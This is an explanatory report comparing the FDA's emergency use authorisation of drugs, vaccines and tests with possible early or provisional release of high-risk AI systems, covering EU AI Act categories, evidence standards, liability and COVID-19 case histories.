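# Emergency authorisation of high-risk AI systems before full evidence of safety

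## What emergency authorisation means and what it sets aside

Emergency authorisation is time-limited permission that an authority grants, because of an emergency, to use a product before the normal evidence or procedure is complete. Medicines regulators have the most practice with it, and the question of whether to grant it now arises for artificial intelligence too. Suppose a developer has a model that finds flaws in software. Hospitals could use it this month to patch the systems that hold their records and run their equipment, before criminals exploit the flaws. The developer's safety tests will take three more months, and they may show that the model would help criminals just as much. Someone has to decide whether the hospitals can use the model now, and on what terms.

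In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise the emergency use of drugs, vaccines and medical devices through an Emergency Use Authorization (EUA). Congress created this power in the Project BioShield Act of 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities*. Unlike an EUA, ordinary approval requires a product's maker to supply all the evidence that the law demands, and it does not lapse when an emergency ends.

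Provisional release is broader than emergency authorisation. It covers any release before the evidence is complete that is limited in time, users or uses and that someone can withdraw, whether or not there is an emergency. If the developer gave its model to forty vetted hospital security teams for three months and kept the power to cut them off, that would be a provisional release. It would be an emergency authorisation only if an authority permitted it because of an emergency, such as a wave of attacks on hospitals. EU law already provides for temporary use without an emergency. In an AI regulatory sandbox, companies develop and test a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before it goes on the market, sometimes in real-world conditions. Legislators revised the sandbox rules in July 2026 in a regulation available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

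### Which AI systems are high-risk

In discussions of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), a system is often called high-risk if its failure or misuse could seriously harm people. The EU's AI Act defines the term more narrowly, based mostly on what a system is for. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and a third party must assess that product. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act; the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

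The July 2026 regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the product route. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The two senses of "high-risk" do not always cover the same systems. A program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk in EU law even though its worst failure is an unfair rejection. Misuse of the flaw-finding model could shut down a hospital, but the model would probably fall outside the legal category because the Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, records that legislators moved the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, and that those for regulated products will apply from August 2028.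 Until then, an emergency exception from these duties would have little effect, though older product law, such as the rules for medical devices, continues to apply.

### The ordinary routes to market

After laboratory and animal work, a drug's maker tests it in a small group of people, mainly to learn about safety and dose (phase 1), then in a larger group of patients to look for signs that it works (phase 2), and finally in hundreds or thousands (phase 3). Phase 3 is usually a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the drug and who receives a placebo or the existing treatment, so that a large difference in outcome is hard to explain by anything but the drug.

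The FDA then judges safety and effectiveness together. The AI Now Institute, a research group that has compared drug regulation with AI, explains that the agency cannot separate them because a more effective drug may have worse side effects, and whether those are acceptable depends on the disease. The maker carries the burden of proof throughout. It has to pass what the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) calls "approval gates" before it may test the product on humans and again before it may sell it.

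For high-risk AI systems in the EU, the corresponding step is conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most listed systems, including those for hiring, credit and policing, check their own compliance through "internal control", without an outside body. Providers of biometric systems, the exception on the list, may do this only if they have fully applied the official technical standards or the common specifications that stand in for them. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated for such checks. AI in a regulated product follows the procedure for that product, and the Omnibus clarifies that the presence of high-risk AI does not by itself require the manufacturer to involve a third party.

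An emergency exception for a drug gives up months or years of clinical trials supervised by a regulator, while an exception for an AI system used in hiring or policing may give up no more than the provider's own documented check. The AI exception therefore gives up less, but it is also harder to justify, since a provider that is ready to deploy should be close to finishing its own paperwork.

Developers of frontier models routinely run evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure what a model can do, including dangerous things. They also commission red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model to make it misbehave, and publish a system card, which describes the tests, the results and the safeguards. In most places, no law requires these steps before release. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models already apply, but they do not include obtaining approval before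 release. Drawing on sources up to July 2024, the AI Now Institute found that many AI systems in the United States went into commercial use without any standardised evaluation, and that regulators mostly stepped in after harm had occurred.

Emergency authorisation makes an exception to a rule, and for frontier models that rule is usually the developer's own. If the company releases the flaw-finding model to hospitals early, it sets aside its safety framework, the published rules on which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires. It does not need an outside authority's agreement to do so.

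To change this, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended a legal approval gate for foundation models, its term for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The AI Now Institute was more doubtful. It argued that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so nobody can test it for safety and effectiveness the way FDA tests a drug for one disease, and that FDA-style review suits particular applications better. An emergency request avoids part of this difficulty because it names a use. A regulator can ask whether the model helps hospital staff patch their systems without evaluating every other use. But a model that a hospital obtains for patching still has all its other capabilities, so part of the difficulty remains.

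The AI Now Institute also objected that red-teaming tests only for risks and vulnerabilities, not whether the product works, and that companies choose their own measures. This matters more in an emergency because the case for early release rests on what people lose by waiting, which red-team results don't measure. For the hospitals, that loss depends on how many dangerous flaws their staff would repair in the three months, which may be far fewer than the model can find.

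### How full "full evidence" is

The evidence behind an ordinary approval is never complete. Suppose a trial gives a drug to *n* people. If the true rate of a particular harm is *p*, the chance that none of them suffers it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If a trial of 3,000 people finds no cases, it therefore rules out, with reasonable confidence, only harms that affect more than about one user in a thousand. A trial of that size has about a three in four chance of missing a harm that affects one user in 10,000. If five million people then took the drug, about 500 of them would suffer that harm.

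Regulators keep monitoring products after approval. The FDA collects reports from doctors, insurers and manufacturers and searches electronic health records for patterns of harm, though the AI Now Institute judges its powers at this stage to be much weaker than before approval. Ordinary approval also includes compromises to save time. Trials may use a surrogate end point, a quick measure that stands in for a slow one, such as whether a tumour shrinks instead of whether the cancer goes into remission.

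Emergency authorisation therefore lowers a standard of evidence that already fell short of certainty. That standard is harder to set for AI. The arithmetic above assumes that the people in the trial resemble the people who will take the drug, and test cases for an AI system may resemble its later use much less closely. Developers also update AI systems often, whereas a drug stays the same, so evidence about one version of a system may not hold for the next.

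### Two errors

The gatekeeper who decides on a release can err by releasing something harmful or by withholding something good. With any given body of evidence, the gatekeeper can reduce one error only by increasing the other, because a stricter standard stops more harmful products but also holds back more good ones. More evidence reduces both errors, but it takes time to collect, and in an emergency people are harmed in the meantime.

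Wrongly withholding a good product is a less visible error than wrongly releasing a harmful one. A patient injured by a drug has a diagnosis and may sue, but when a patient dies because a drug was still in review, the records attribute the death to the disease. In the hospital case, if criminals use the released model in an attack, investigators can trace the attack to the release. If criminals instead break in through a flaw that the withheld model would have found, investigators will blame them and the hospital's slow patching, without mentioning the company's decision three months earlier to withhold the model. Release also produces incident reports that reveal mistakes, whereas withholding a product produces no information about the good it would have done. A pandemic's daily death count or an organised patient group can make the loss from withholding visible, but that is unusual.

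The common argument that gatekeepers are too cautious fits public officials, who take the blame for approving a harmful drug and get little credit for approving a useful one quickly. It fits frontier models badly, because the gatekeeper is usually the developer, which earns nothing from a model it holds back, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people.

### The parts of an emergency pathway

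Any emergency pathway needs a trigger, a standard of evidence, a decision-maker, conditions, an expiry and a means of withdrawal. The EUA has all of them and is a convenient model to compare with the hospital case.

The trigger is the event that opens the emergency pathway. Before FDA can issue an EUA, the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) must declare that circumstances justify emergency use, and the threat of an emergency can be enough. According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page, the Secretary made such a declaration in August 2025 for animal drugs against the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh, after finding a "significant potential" for an emergency. Including potential emergencies helps with preparation, but it also makes the trigger easy to stretch. Criminals may attack hospitals at any time, and if that possibility were enough, the emergency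 route for security models would become the ordinary one.

An emergency use authorization (EUA) temporarily allows a product to be used on less evidence than approval requires. Under FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), it must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Regulators must therefore still weigh benefit against risk in an emergency.

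Who makes the decision matters as much as the standard they apply. Under an EUA, according to FDA's *Summary of Process for EUA Issuance*, the Secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency use, and the FDA Commissioner then rules on each product in consultation with the federal preparedness office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. The manufacturer may apply but makes neither decision, whereas a developer that releases its own model early, citing an emergency it identified itself, makes both.

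Conditions limit the damage if the decision turns out to be wrong. FDA can restrict who distributes a product and who receives it. As far as the emergency allows, it must also require makers of unapproved products to keep records, require monitoring of adverse events, and ensure that recipients are told the known risks, how much is unknown and that they can refuse. Most of these conditions could be applied to the hospital model by limiting access to vetted teams, logging every use and requiring teams to report misuse. The right to refuse is harder to apply because, as the AI Now Institute points out, the user of an AI system is often not the person it is used on. A hospital can decline the model, but a leaked or misused copy could attack other computers whose owners had no such choice.

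The permission also has to end. An EUA generally lasts as long as the declaration behind it, which can be years, although FDA insists that an EUA is no long-term alternative to approval. HHS issued its COVID-19 declarations in February and March 2020, and they will terminate on 26 December 2026 for devices and 29 June 2027 for drugs and biological products, according to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). After that, manufacturers will need ordinary approval. FDA's current authorisations still include a test for the MERS coronavirus that it first authorised in June 2013. A fixed end date is a stronger limit than an expiry that depends on someone declaring the emergency over. For the hospital model, that date could be three months away, when the missing safety tests should be finished.

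Withdrawal ends the permission early. FDA may revoke an EUA when reports of harm accumulate, when the product proves ineffective or when the original criteria no longer hold. Stocks of an unapproved product then need disposal, though patients already in treatment may continue if their doctor finds it necessary. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close every account in an afternoon, faster than any drug recall. If it has published the model as open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, it cannot recall the copies. Even with a hosted model, a dishonest user whose account is closed still knows the software flaws they have already found, and hospitals that have not patched them remain vulnerable.

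## How emergency authorisation of drugs and vaccines works

FDA's power to issue an emergency use authorisation (EUA) comes from section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US statute on medicines. The section sets a low minimum standard of evidence and leaves much to FDA's judgement. In 2020 FDA used that judgement to ask COVID-19 vaccine makers for far more evidence than the statute requires.

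### Declaration and request

The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* allows four grounds for the HHS Secretary's declaration. The Secretary of Homeland Security can find a heightened risk of a domestic attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. The defence secretary can find a similar risk to US forces, and did so on 15 July 2026, according to HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026). The HHS Secretary can find a public health emergency that affects national security or the health of Americans abroad. The fourth ground is a "material threat" that the government has identified under a separate preparedness law.

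All four grounds concern dangerous agents or diseases, and section 564 covers only drugs, medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. A wave of ransomware attacks on hospitals could not qualify, no matter how many patients it endangered. Congress specified the qualifying kinds of emergency in advance, so officials decide only whether one of them exists.

The HHS Secretary can widen an emergency determination after it is made. A 2013 determination covered only H7N9, a strain of bird flu. In July 2024 the Secretary extended it to all influenza A viruses with pandemic potential. The 2013 declaration and the tests authorised under it stayed in force, according to FDA. The COVID-19 declarations that allowed emergency use were legally separate from the general public health emergency that HHS declared on 31 January 2020, so emergency use could continue after that emergency ended.

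A company or a government body then asks FDA to authorise a product. FDA encourages developers to send in their data earlier, even before any emergency exists, and says it can then issue an authorisation within hours or days. The request should set out the evidence on safety and effectiveness, the available alternatives, the manufacturing sites and the quantity in stock. It should also describe the gaps in the data and include the case report forms of all patients who died during the clinical studies. In a fast-moving emergency FDA will consider an incomplete request, but it warns that it may refuse if data are missing.

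### The four tests

FDA may authorise the product only if it concludes that:

1. the agent named in the declaration can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition;
2. it is reasonable to believe, on all the scientific evidence available, that the product "may be effective" in diagnosing, treating or preventing it;
3. the known and potential benefits of the product outweigh its known and potential risks; and
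4. there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

FDA broadly interprets the requirement that there be no adequate, approved and available alternative. An approved drug counts as unavailable if supplies cannot meet the whole need, and as inadequate if some patients are allergic to it or the agent causing the disease may be resistant to it. A new product can therefore qualify for emergency authorisation while a good approved one is on the market.

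The EUA pathway differs most from ordinary approval in its "may be effective" test. Ordinary approval requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021), meaning adequate and well-controlled trials from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. FDA has traditionally looked for two such trials, although one with good supporting evidence can suffice. For an EUA, the statute requires data from controlled trials only "if available", and laboratory results, animal studies and published case reports can all count.

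An invented trial illustrates the gap between the two standards. Doctors give a new drug to 40 patients and a placebo to another 40. Eight patients die in the drug group and twelve in the placebo group, so the death rates are 20% and 30%. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from a death rate 29 percentage points lower with the drug to one 9 points higher. The drug could therefore prevent many deaths or cause some. The trial does not provide substantial evidence, but if the drug also stopped the virus in the laboratory and protected infected animals, an official could reasonably believe that it may be effective.

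The decision then depends mostly on the third test. When a product has been little studied, much of its benefit and risk is only potential, and the statute gives no rule for weighing the two. FDA decides case by case and adjusts to the urgency. When companies ask for an authorisation before an emergency, FDA expects only comparatively mature products to pass "in all but the most catastrophic scenarios". The U.S. Code also commits these decisions to the agency's discretion, so courts have little scope to review them. The main safeguards against a poor judgement are the choice of who makes it and the duty to publish the reasons.

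### Conditions and the option to refuse

An authorisation letter states the permitted use and FDA's conclusions about benefit and risk. It comes with fact sheets for health workers and for recipients. FDA expects the health workers' sheet to be only a few pages long and advises companies to write it for the person with the most basic training, who may be handing out the drug.

The recipient's fact sheet replaces the consent procedure used in a clinical trial. Emergency use does not legally count as a clinical investigation, so the usual rules on informed consent do not apply, as Krause and Gruber (2020) point out in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Recipients must instead be told that they can refuse, of any consequences of refusing, and what the alternatives are. In July 2021, however, lawyers at the US Justice Department concluded that section 564 requires only that people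 receive this information, and that employers and universities could still make an EUA vaccine compulsory.

FDA must require monitoring of adverse events, but it need not require anyone to collect and analyse data on whether the product works. The statute therefore does not automatically require trials to be finished. FDA can make this a condition of authorisation, and for COVID-19 vaccines it asked companies to plan for continued trials before it would authorise a vaccine.

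FDA can also relax other rules, including those on good manufacturing practice and prescriptions. Authorisation does not require any company to make or distribute the product.

### Revocation and expiry

While an authorisation lasts, FDA must review it periodically and check the product's progress towards approval. After a year, FDA must also write to the company explaining the obstacles to approval and what FDA and the company should each do to overcome them. The statute sets no penalty if the obstacles remain. For products authorised in preparation for an emergency, FDA says it may reconsider the authorisation if the company has stopped working towards approval.

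Even if a product still meets the four tests, FDA may revoke its EUA when "other circumstances" make revocation appropriate to protect public health or safety. This ground is broad enough for FDA to withdraw a product for reasons that have little to do with new evidence of harm. FDA relied on it on 27 August 2025 to end the authorisations for the Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. In *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025), FDA cited widespread immunity and the approved vaccines that now existed for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with a condition that put them at high risk. It said that safety concerns were not the basis for the revocations. The approvals did not cover healthy younger people.

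Advance notice before a declaration ends gives companies time to seek approval and hospitals time to dispose of stock. For COVID-19, the HHS Secretary gave makers of drugs and biological products a year's notice and device makers 180 days. Some products had already moved partly to ordinary approval. For example, FDA approved the antiviral Paxlovid for high-risk adults in May 2023, but its use in adolescents still depends on an EUA, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products*.

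### The higher bar for COVID-19 vaccines

A patient in intensive care may benefit from a poorly tested drug because the disease is likely to kill them anyway. A vaccine is given to millions of healthy people, most of whom would never have become seriously ill, so even a rare side effect can outweigh the benefit. For this reason, the FDA's October 2020 guidance *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* called for at least one well-designed phase 3 trial with clear and compelling results.

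Under FDA's guidance, the trial had to show that the vaccine was at least 50% effective, meaning that vaccinated people had at most half as many cases as people given a placebo. The lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 30%. At least half of the participants in the phase 3 data had to have been followed for at least two months after their last dose. FDA also wanted well over 3,000 vaccine recipients followed for serious side effects for at least a month.

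The confidence bound prevents a small trial from passing by luck. With 5 cases among the vaccinated and 10 in an equally large placebo group, the estimated efficacy is 50%, but the confidence interval runs from −46% to 83%, and a negative value would mean that the vaccine causes cases. A trial with an estimated efficacy of exactly 50% needs about 150 cases in total before its lower bound exceeds 30%, though a trial of a much more effective vaccine needs far fewer.

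FDA was also concerned about enhanced respiratory disease, an effect some vaccines can have of making a later infection worse. The guidance suggested that five severe cases in the placebo group would generally be enough to see whether severe illness was more common among the vaccinated. If the vaccine made no difference and five severe cases occurred in total, the chance that all five would be in the placebo group is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. Such a split is therefore fairly good evidence that the vaccine does not make severe disease more likely, though five cases are too few to measure how well the vaccine prevents it.

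Krause and Gruber, who both worked in FDA's vaccine office, explained the choice of two months of follow-up. Side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks of the injection, so two months leaves time to notice and examine them. Early antibodies peak within about a month, so in a shorter trial brief protection might look lasting. For ordinary licensure, FDA generally wants at least six months of safety follow-up, and the trials of one shingles vaccine followed participants for a median of more than three years.

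They also argued that a shorter period could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorisation. This is a prediction about public trust by officials defending their own agency's rule, and they offered no measurements to support it. The biological argument is stronger, but it does not settle whether the last few weeks of follow-up were worth the infections that occurred during them, which depends on how fast the virus was spreading.

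CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* reported that the two-month rule would probably rule out a vaccine before the presidential election in November. *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020), from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described reports that the White House had blocked the stricter terms. FDA disclosed some of its advice in briefing papers for its outside advisers and issued the guidance itself a few hours later. It also promised to put each vaccine before those advisers in an open meeting.

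Section 564 gives so little guidance on how much evidence is enough that FDA would have had trouble defending any particular threshold once a popular vaccine was awaiting authorisation. FDA published numerical thresholds before the results came in, which made it harder for the agency, the companies or the White House to change them afterwards. But the thresholds were not binding, and FDA could have weakened them by issuing a new document.

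### The Pfizer-BioNTech trial

Pfizer and BioNTech ran the trial behind the first US authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine. Researchers randomly assigned 43,548 people aged 16 or over to receive two doses of either the vaccine or a placebo, 21 days apart. Of these, 21,720 received the vaccine and 21,728 the placebo. Starting seven days after the second dose, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group developed symptoms and tested positive.

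Vaccine efficacy is the proportion by which the vaccine reduces the risk:

efficacy = 1 − (risk with vaccine ÷ risk with placebo)
= 1 − (8/21,720) ÷ (162/21,728)
= 1 − 0.00037 ÷ 0.00746
≈ 0.95, or 95%

The published analysis used a slightly different denominator, the time that participants without earlier infection had spent at risk, and also gave 95%. The interval was about 90% to 98%, so even its lower end was far above the 50% that FDA had asked for in the central estimate. If the vaccine had done nothing, each of the 170 cases would have been equally likely to occur in either group, and a split of 8 to 162 would have been practically impossible.

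Efficacy is a relative measure. In absolute terms, about 7.5 in every 1,000 people in the placebo group fell ill during the period counted, compared with 0.4 in the vaccine group, so vaccinating about 141 people prevented one case in that short time. Vaccinating ten million people in the same conditions would prevent about 71,000 cases, which gives a rough idea of how many cases a delay of similar length would fail to prevent.

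The emergency helped to produce this evidence, because the virus was spreading so widely that the trial recorded the cases it needed within months. A trial of a vaccine against a rare disease might have taken years to record as many. The same problem would arise with an AI system meant to prevent a rare event, such as a major attack on the power grid.

The trial provided less evidence on safety. The median follow-up was about two months after the second dose, just over FDA's minimum. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, a trial with about 21,700 vaccine recipients can rule out with reasonable confidence only harms that affect more than one person in about 7,000. Of the ten severe cases that began after the first dose, nine were in the placebo group, which was evidence against enhanced disease. Nobody could yet know how well protection would hold after six months or a year. FDA issued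 the EUA on 11 December 2020 with these questions open.

Authorisation then made these questions harder to answer. A volunteer who may have received a placebo has good reason to leave the trial once the real vaccine is available. If enough volunteers leave, the trial loses its comparison group, and with it part of the evidence that was meant to justify the early release. Under the guidance, an EUA was not in itself a reason to stop blinded follow-up, in which participants do not know what they received, and companies had to explain how they would deal with people leaving. Krause and Gruber warned that immediately vaccinating everyone in the placebo group could jeopardise full approval, and that later and possibly better vaccines would also need placebo comparisons. But keeping volunteers on a placebo conflicted with their own interests, since they had accepted the risk of going without a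 vaccine when nobody else could have one either.

### Other routes to early use

The EUA is one of several ways to make a medicine available early, and some of them need no emergency.

| Route | Trigger | Evidence | Duration | Duty to finish trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Use Authorization (US) | Declaration by the HHS Secretary | Product "may be effective"; benefits outweigh risks | Until the declaration ends or FDA revokes | Only if FDA makes it a condition |
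| Accelerated approval (US) | Serious disease; advantage over existing treatments | Substantial evidence of an effect on a measure reasonably likely to predict benefit | No fixed end; FDA can withdraw it | Yes, trials to confirm the benefit |
| Expanded access (US) | Patients with a serious disease, no satisfactory alternative and no access to a trial | Potential benefit justifies the risk; more evidence for larger groups | The treatment or programme | No new duty, but access must not interfere with trials |
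| Conditional marketing authorisation (EU) | Unmet medical need, including in emergencies | Positive balance of benefit and risk on less complete data | One year, renewable | Yes, specific obligations with deadlines |
| Temporary authorisation (UK) | Suspected or confirmed spread of a disease, toxin, chemical or radiation | No fixed standard; the regulator judges | Temporary; the regulator can withdraw it | Only if the regulator makes it a condition |
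| Emergency Use Listing (World Health Organization) | Usually a public health emergency of international concern | Benefits likely to outweigh risks on the available data | Usually 12 months, then reassessment | Yes, the maker undertakes to complete development |

In December 2020 the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine went through four of these routes, largely on evidence from the same trial. The UK authorised it on 2 December, the United States on 11 December and the EU on 21 December, and the World Health Organization (WHO) listed it on 31 December. WHO's listing helps United Nations agencies decide what to buy and countries without a large regulator decide what to allow, but it does not itself permit sale. WHO's draft criteria had proposed three months of efficacy follow-up, a month more than the median follow-up FDA asked for, so experts disagreed on the minimum even in the same emergency.

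The EU's conditional authorisation has the strictest requirements after approval. It expires after a year unless the regulator renews it, and the company must deliver the missing studies on a schedule. An EUA has neither feature by default. Accelerated approval requires further trials but has no expiry date, so a company can profit from a drug while its confirmatory trial is late. In 2022 Congress tried to reduce this problem by allowing the FDA to require that the trial be under way before approval.

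FDA suggests expanded access instead of an EUA when there are few or no data on a product's safety or efficacy. Patients receive the product under the rules for experimental medicines, with informed consent and ethical review, and usually in small numbers. A developer giving an untested AI model to a handful of vetted users is closer to expanded access than to an EUA. The comparison is a reason to expose fewer people to a product when less is known about it.

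### Liability and compensation

Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, HHS can issue a declaration that gives those who make, distribute and administer emergency products immunity from lawsuits over injuries. According to FDA, this immunity covers products authorised under an EUA, and the only exception is wilful misconduct. The declaration is separate from the one that permits emergency use, and the two can end at different times. In December 2024 HHS extended the immunity for COVID-19 products to the end of 2029, more than two years after the last COVID-19 drug authorisations will lapse.

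The argument for shielding companies from lawsuits is that the risk of being sued may lead them to hold back a product that would do far more good than harm. Suppose a vaccine sells for $20, is given to 100 million people, and seriously injures one in 100,000 of them. At $1 million for each of the 1,000 injuries, the claims would total $1 billion, half the company's revenue from the vaccine. Without immunity, the company might sensibly wait for more evidence or stay out of the market, because it would face these claims while most of the benefit, in illness avoided and hospitals kept open, went to other people.

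The liability shield also removes a reason to be careful. A manufacturer that ignores an early warning through ordinary negligence has the same protection as one that investigates it. With vaccines, the FDA partly makes up for this because it does not profit from sales, inspects the evidence and can revoke the authorisation. The shield would be much more dangerous for a frontier model whose developer decides whether to release it, because no outside body would check the decision.

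People injured by a protected product can apply to a federal fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, instead of suing. They must apply within a year and pay their own lawyers, and they cannot appeal to a court. The separate federal programme for routine vaccines does allow court appeals. By 1 June 2026, the Countermeasures programme had decided 7,407 of 14,152 COVID-19 claims, found 109 eligible for compensation and paid 60, according to official figures relayed in *The Emergency That Will Not Die* (Popular Rationalism, 2026), a blog post campaigning against the PREP Act.

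More than five years after the first vaccinations, almost half of the claims were still waiting for a decision. These figures do not measure how often the vaccines caused harm, because anyone could file a claim and 2,944 of the 7,298 refusals were made because applicants had not sent the medical records the programme requested. A fund that paid promptly could protect companies from ruinous lawsuits without leaving injured people to bear the cost. If payments are slow and rare, people have a reason to refuse the next emergency product, and releasing a product early helps only if people are willing to take it.

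## What happened to products authorised early

From January 2020 to January 2021, FDA issued emergency use authorisations (EUAs) for 393 COVID-19 products: 329 diagnostic tests, 54 other medical devices and 10 drugs or vaccines. Researchers at Tel Aviv University reviewed the evidence behind each one, according to CIDRAP's *Most COVID-related EUAs backed by low-quality data, review finds*. Seven of the ten drugs and vaccines rested largely on randomised trials. Makers of most of the tests had only compared them with tests that FDA had already authorised, and 32 of the 54 devices came with no supporting evidence. By October 2021, FDA had revoked 17 of the 393 authorisations, after a median of 230 days.

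That 4% revocation rate is weak evidence that the other products worked. FDA can't learn that a product is useless unless someone measures its effect, which an EUA need not require. Products later tested in large trials provide better evidence.

### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 FDA authorised two old malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The evidence, described in the memo that later revoked the authorisation (FDA, 2020), was thin. The drugs had stopped the virus in laboratory cells. A brief report on 100 patients in China claimed that chloroquine did better than an unspecified comparison treatment. French researchers had found less virus in 20 patients on hydroxychloroquine than in a comparison group not chosen at random. Doctors already knew the side effects, including dangerous heart rhythms, from decades of use. FDA limited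 the authorisation to patients who could not join a trial.

RECOVERY, a British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to one of several treatments or to usual care, soon produced much better evidence. *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a literature review, reports that 421 of 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine (27.0%) died within 28 days, compared with 790 of 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). The confidence interval for the risk of death ran from 3% lower with the drug to 23% higher, so any benefit was probably very small. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June 2020, after 79 days.

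FDA's pharmacologists had also found a mistake in the original reasoning. The laboratory studies measured the concentration of drug in the fluid around the cells when the virus stopped growing. Researchers had compared that with the total concentration in the lungs, including drug that had accumulated inside the tissue. The pharmacologists argued that drug inside the tissue should not have been counted, and that the authorised doses left far too little free drug to stop the virus. A dose large enough to work would have been toxic. In one small trial of chloroquine in severely ill patients, 16 of 41 on a high dose died within 13 days, compared with 6 of 40 on a low dose. The laboratory studies were available in March, so FDA could have found the mistake before it authorised the drugs, but it granted the request on the day it was made.

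It is unclear how much the authorisation increased the drug's use. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, a pooled analysis of trials, reports that prescriptions soared after the authorisation, but FDA noted that doctors were already using the drugs widely. Revocation did not stop doctors from prescribing hydroxychloroquine, because it was still approved for malaria, lupus and arthritis, and American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other diseases.

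### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection. Doctors transfuse it hoping the donor's antibodies will help the patient. In spring 2020 the Mayo Clinic began coordinating an expanded-access programme for it across the United States. *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (Gustafson, Patel and colleagues, 2022) records that the organisers planned for 5,000 patients and enrolled 105,717. The programme gathered useful information on safety, but it had no control group, so nobody could tell how many patients would have survived without plasma.

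The investigators instead compared patients with each other. They could measure the antibodies in the plasma given to about 3,000 patients, and those who had received more antibodies died less often. FDA repeated the analysis with a different antibody test and got a similar result. It issued an EUA on 23 August 2020. At the announcement its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that plasma might save 35 of every 100 patients. He corrected himself the next day, because the 35% was a relative difference in death rates between two groups that had both received plasma.

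Nobody knew the antibody content at the time of transfusion, so doctors could not have deliberately given healthier patients the stronger plasma. This made the comparison fairer than most observational studies, but it still could not show that plasma was better than no plasma. The difference was clearest among patients treated early who were not on ventilators.

The RECOVERY trial made the missing comparison between convalescent plasma and usual care. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24% of patients in each group died within 28 days (1,399 of 5,795 assigned to plasma and 1,408 of 5,763 assigned to usual care). The investigators announced the result on 15 January 2021, 145 days after the EUA. FDA narrowed the authorisation in February to plasma rich in antibodies, mainly for patients early in their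 illness, and in December to patients with weakened immune systems.

Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner, the last of whom led the expanded-access programme, defend the FDA's decision in *The emergency use authorization for COVID-19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality* (2023). They argue that donated antibodies help only before patients have made their own, and that RECOVERY mostly tested plasma too late, since half its patients had been ill for nine days or more. They also cite two trials in which early treatment outside hospital kept more people from getting worse.

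Among patients who had no antibodies of their own, RECOVERY found that 32% died with plasma and 34% without. That difference could be chance, but it is also consistent with plasma modestly helping these patients. However, FDA first authorised plasma for hospital patients in general, and RECOVERY found no benefit in that wider group.

The American programme treated about nine times as many patients as RECOVERY randomised for plasma, but could not settle the question. Some of its hospitals could have helped to run a randomised trial. Of the 2,239 participating sites that Gustafson and colleagues counted, 308 started a large randomised trial of some COVID-19 drug or biological product before the EUA, but only 78 started a randomised trial of plasma. Nearly half of the sites, however, had started no trial in the two years before the pandemic, and their patients would probably have received no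 plasma without expanded access.

### Antibody tests

Antibody tests look for signs of past infection, and in early 2020 some people hoped they would show who could safely return to work. On 16 March FDA let companies sell them without an EUA if each company validated its own test. The agency was responding to evidence that people without symptoms were spreading the virus, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

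Tests flooded the market. *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) reports that some companies had falsified their data or made false claims. In early May, about seven weeks after the policy took effect, the FDA reversed it, required commercial manufacturers to apply for an emergency use authorisation (EUA), and recommended performance standards. It later sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign ones on an import inspection list, according to Quartz. The trade publication MD+DI reports that the two officials responsible for the policy wrote in 2021 that it "was flawed".

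Even a fairly accurate antibody test could mislead when few people had been infected. Suppose a test detects 90% of past infections and wrongly gives a positive result to 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people of whom 50 have been infected, it correctly identifies 45 but also gives about 48 false positives. More than half of those who test positive have never had the virus, and some of them may stop taking precautions. Many of the tests sold that spring were less accurate than this.

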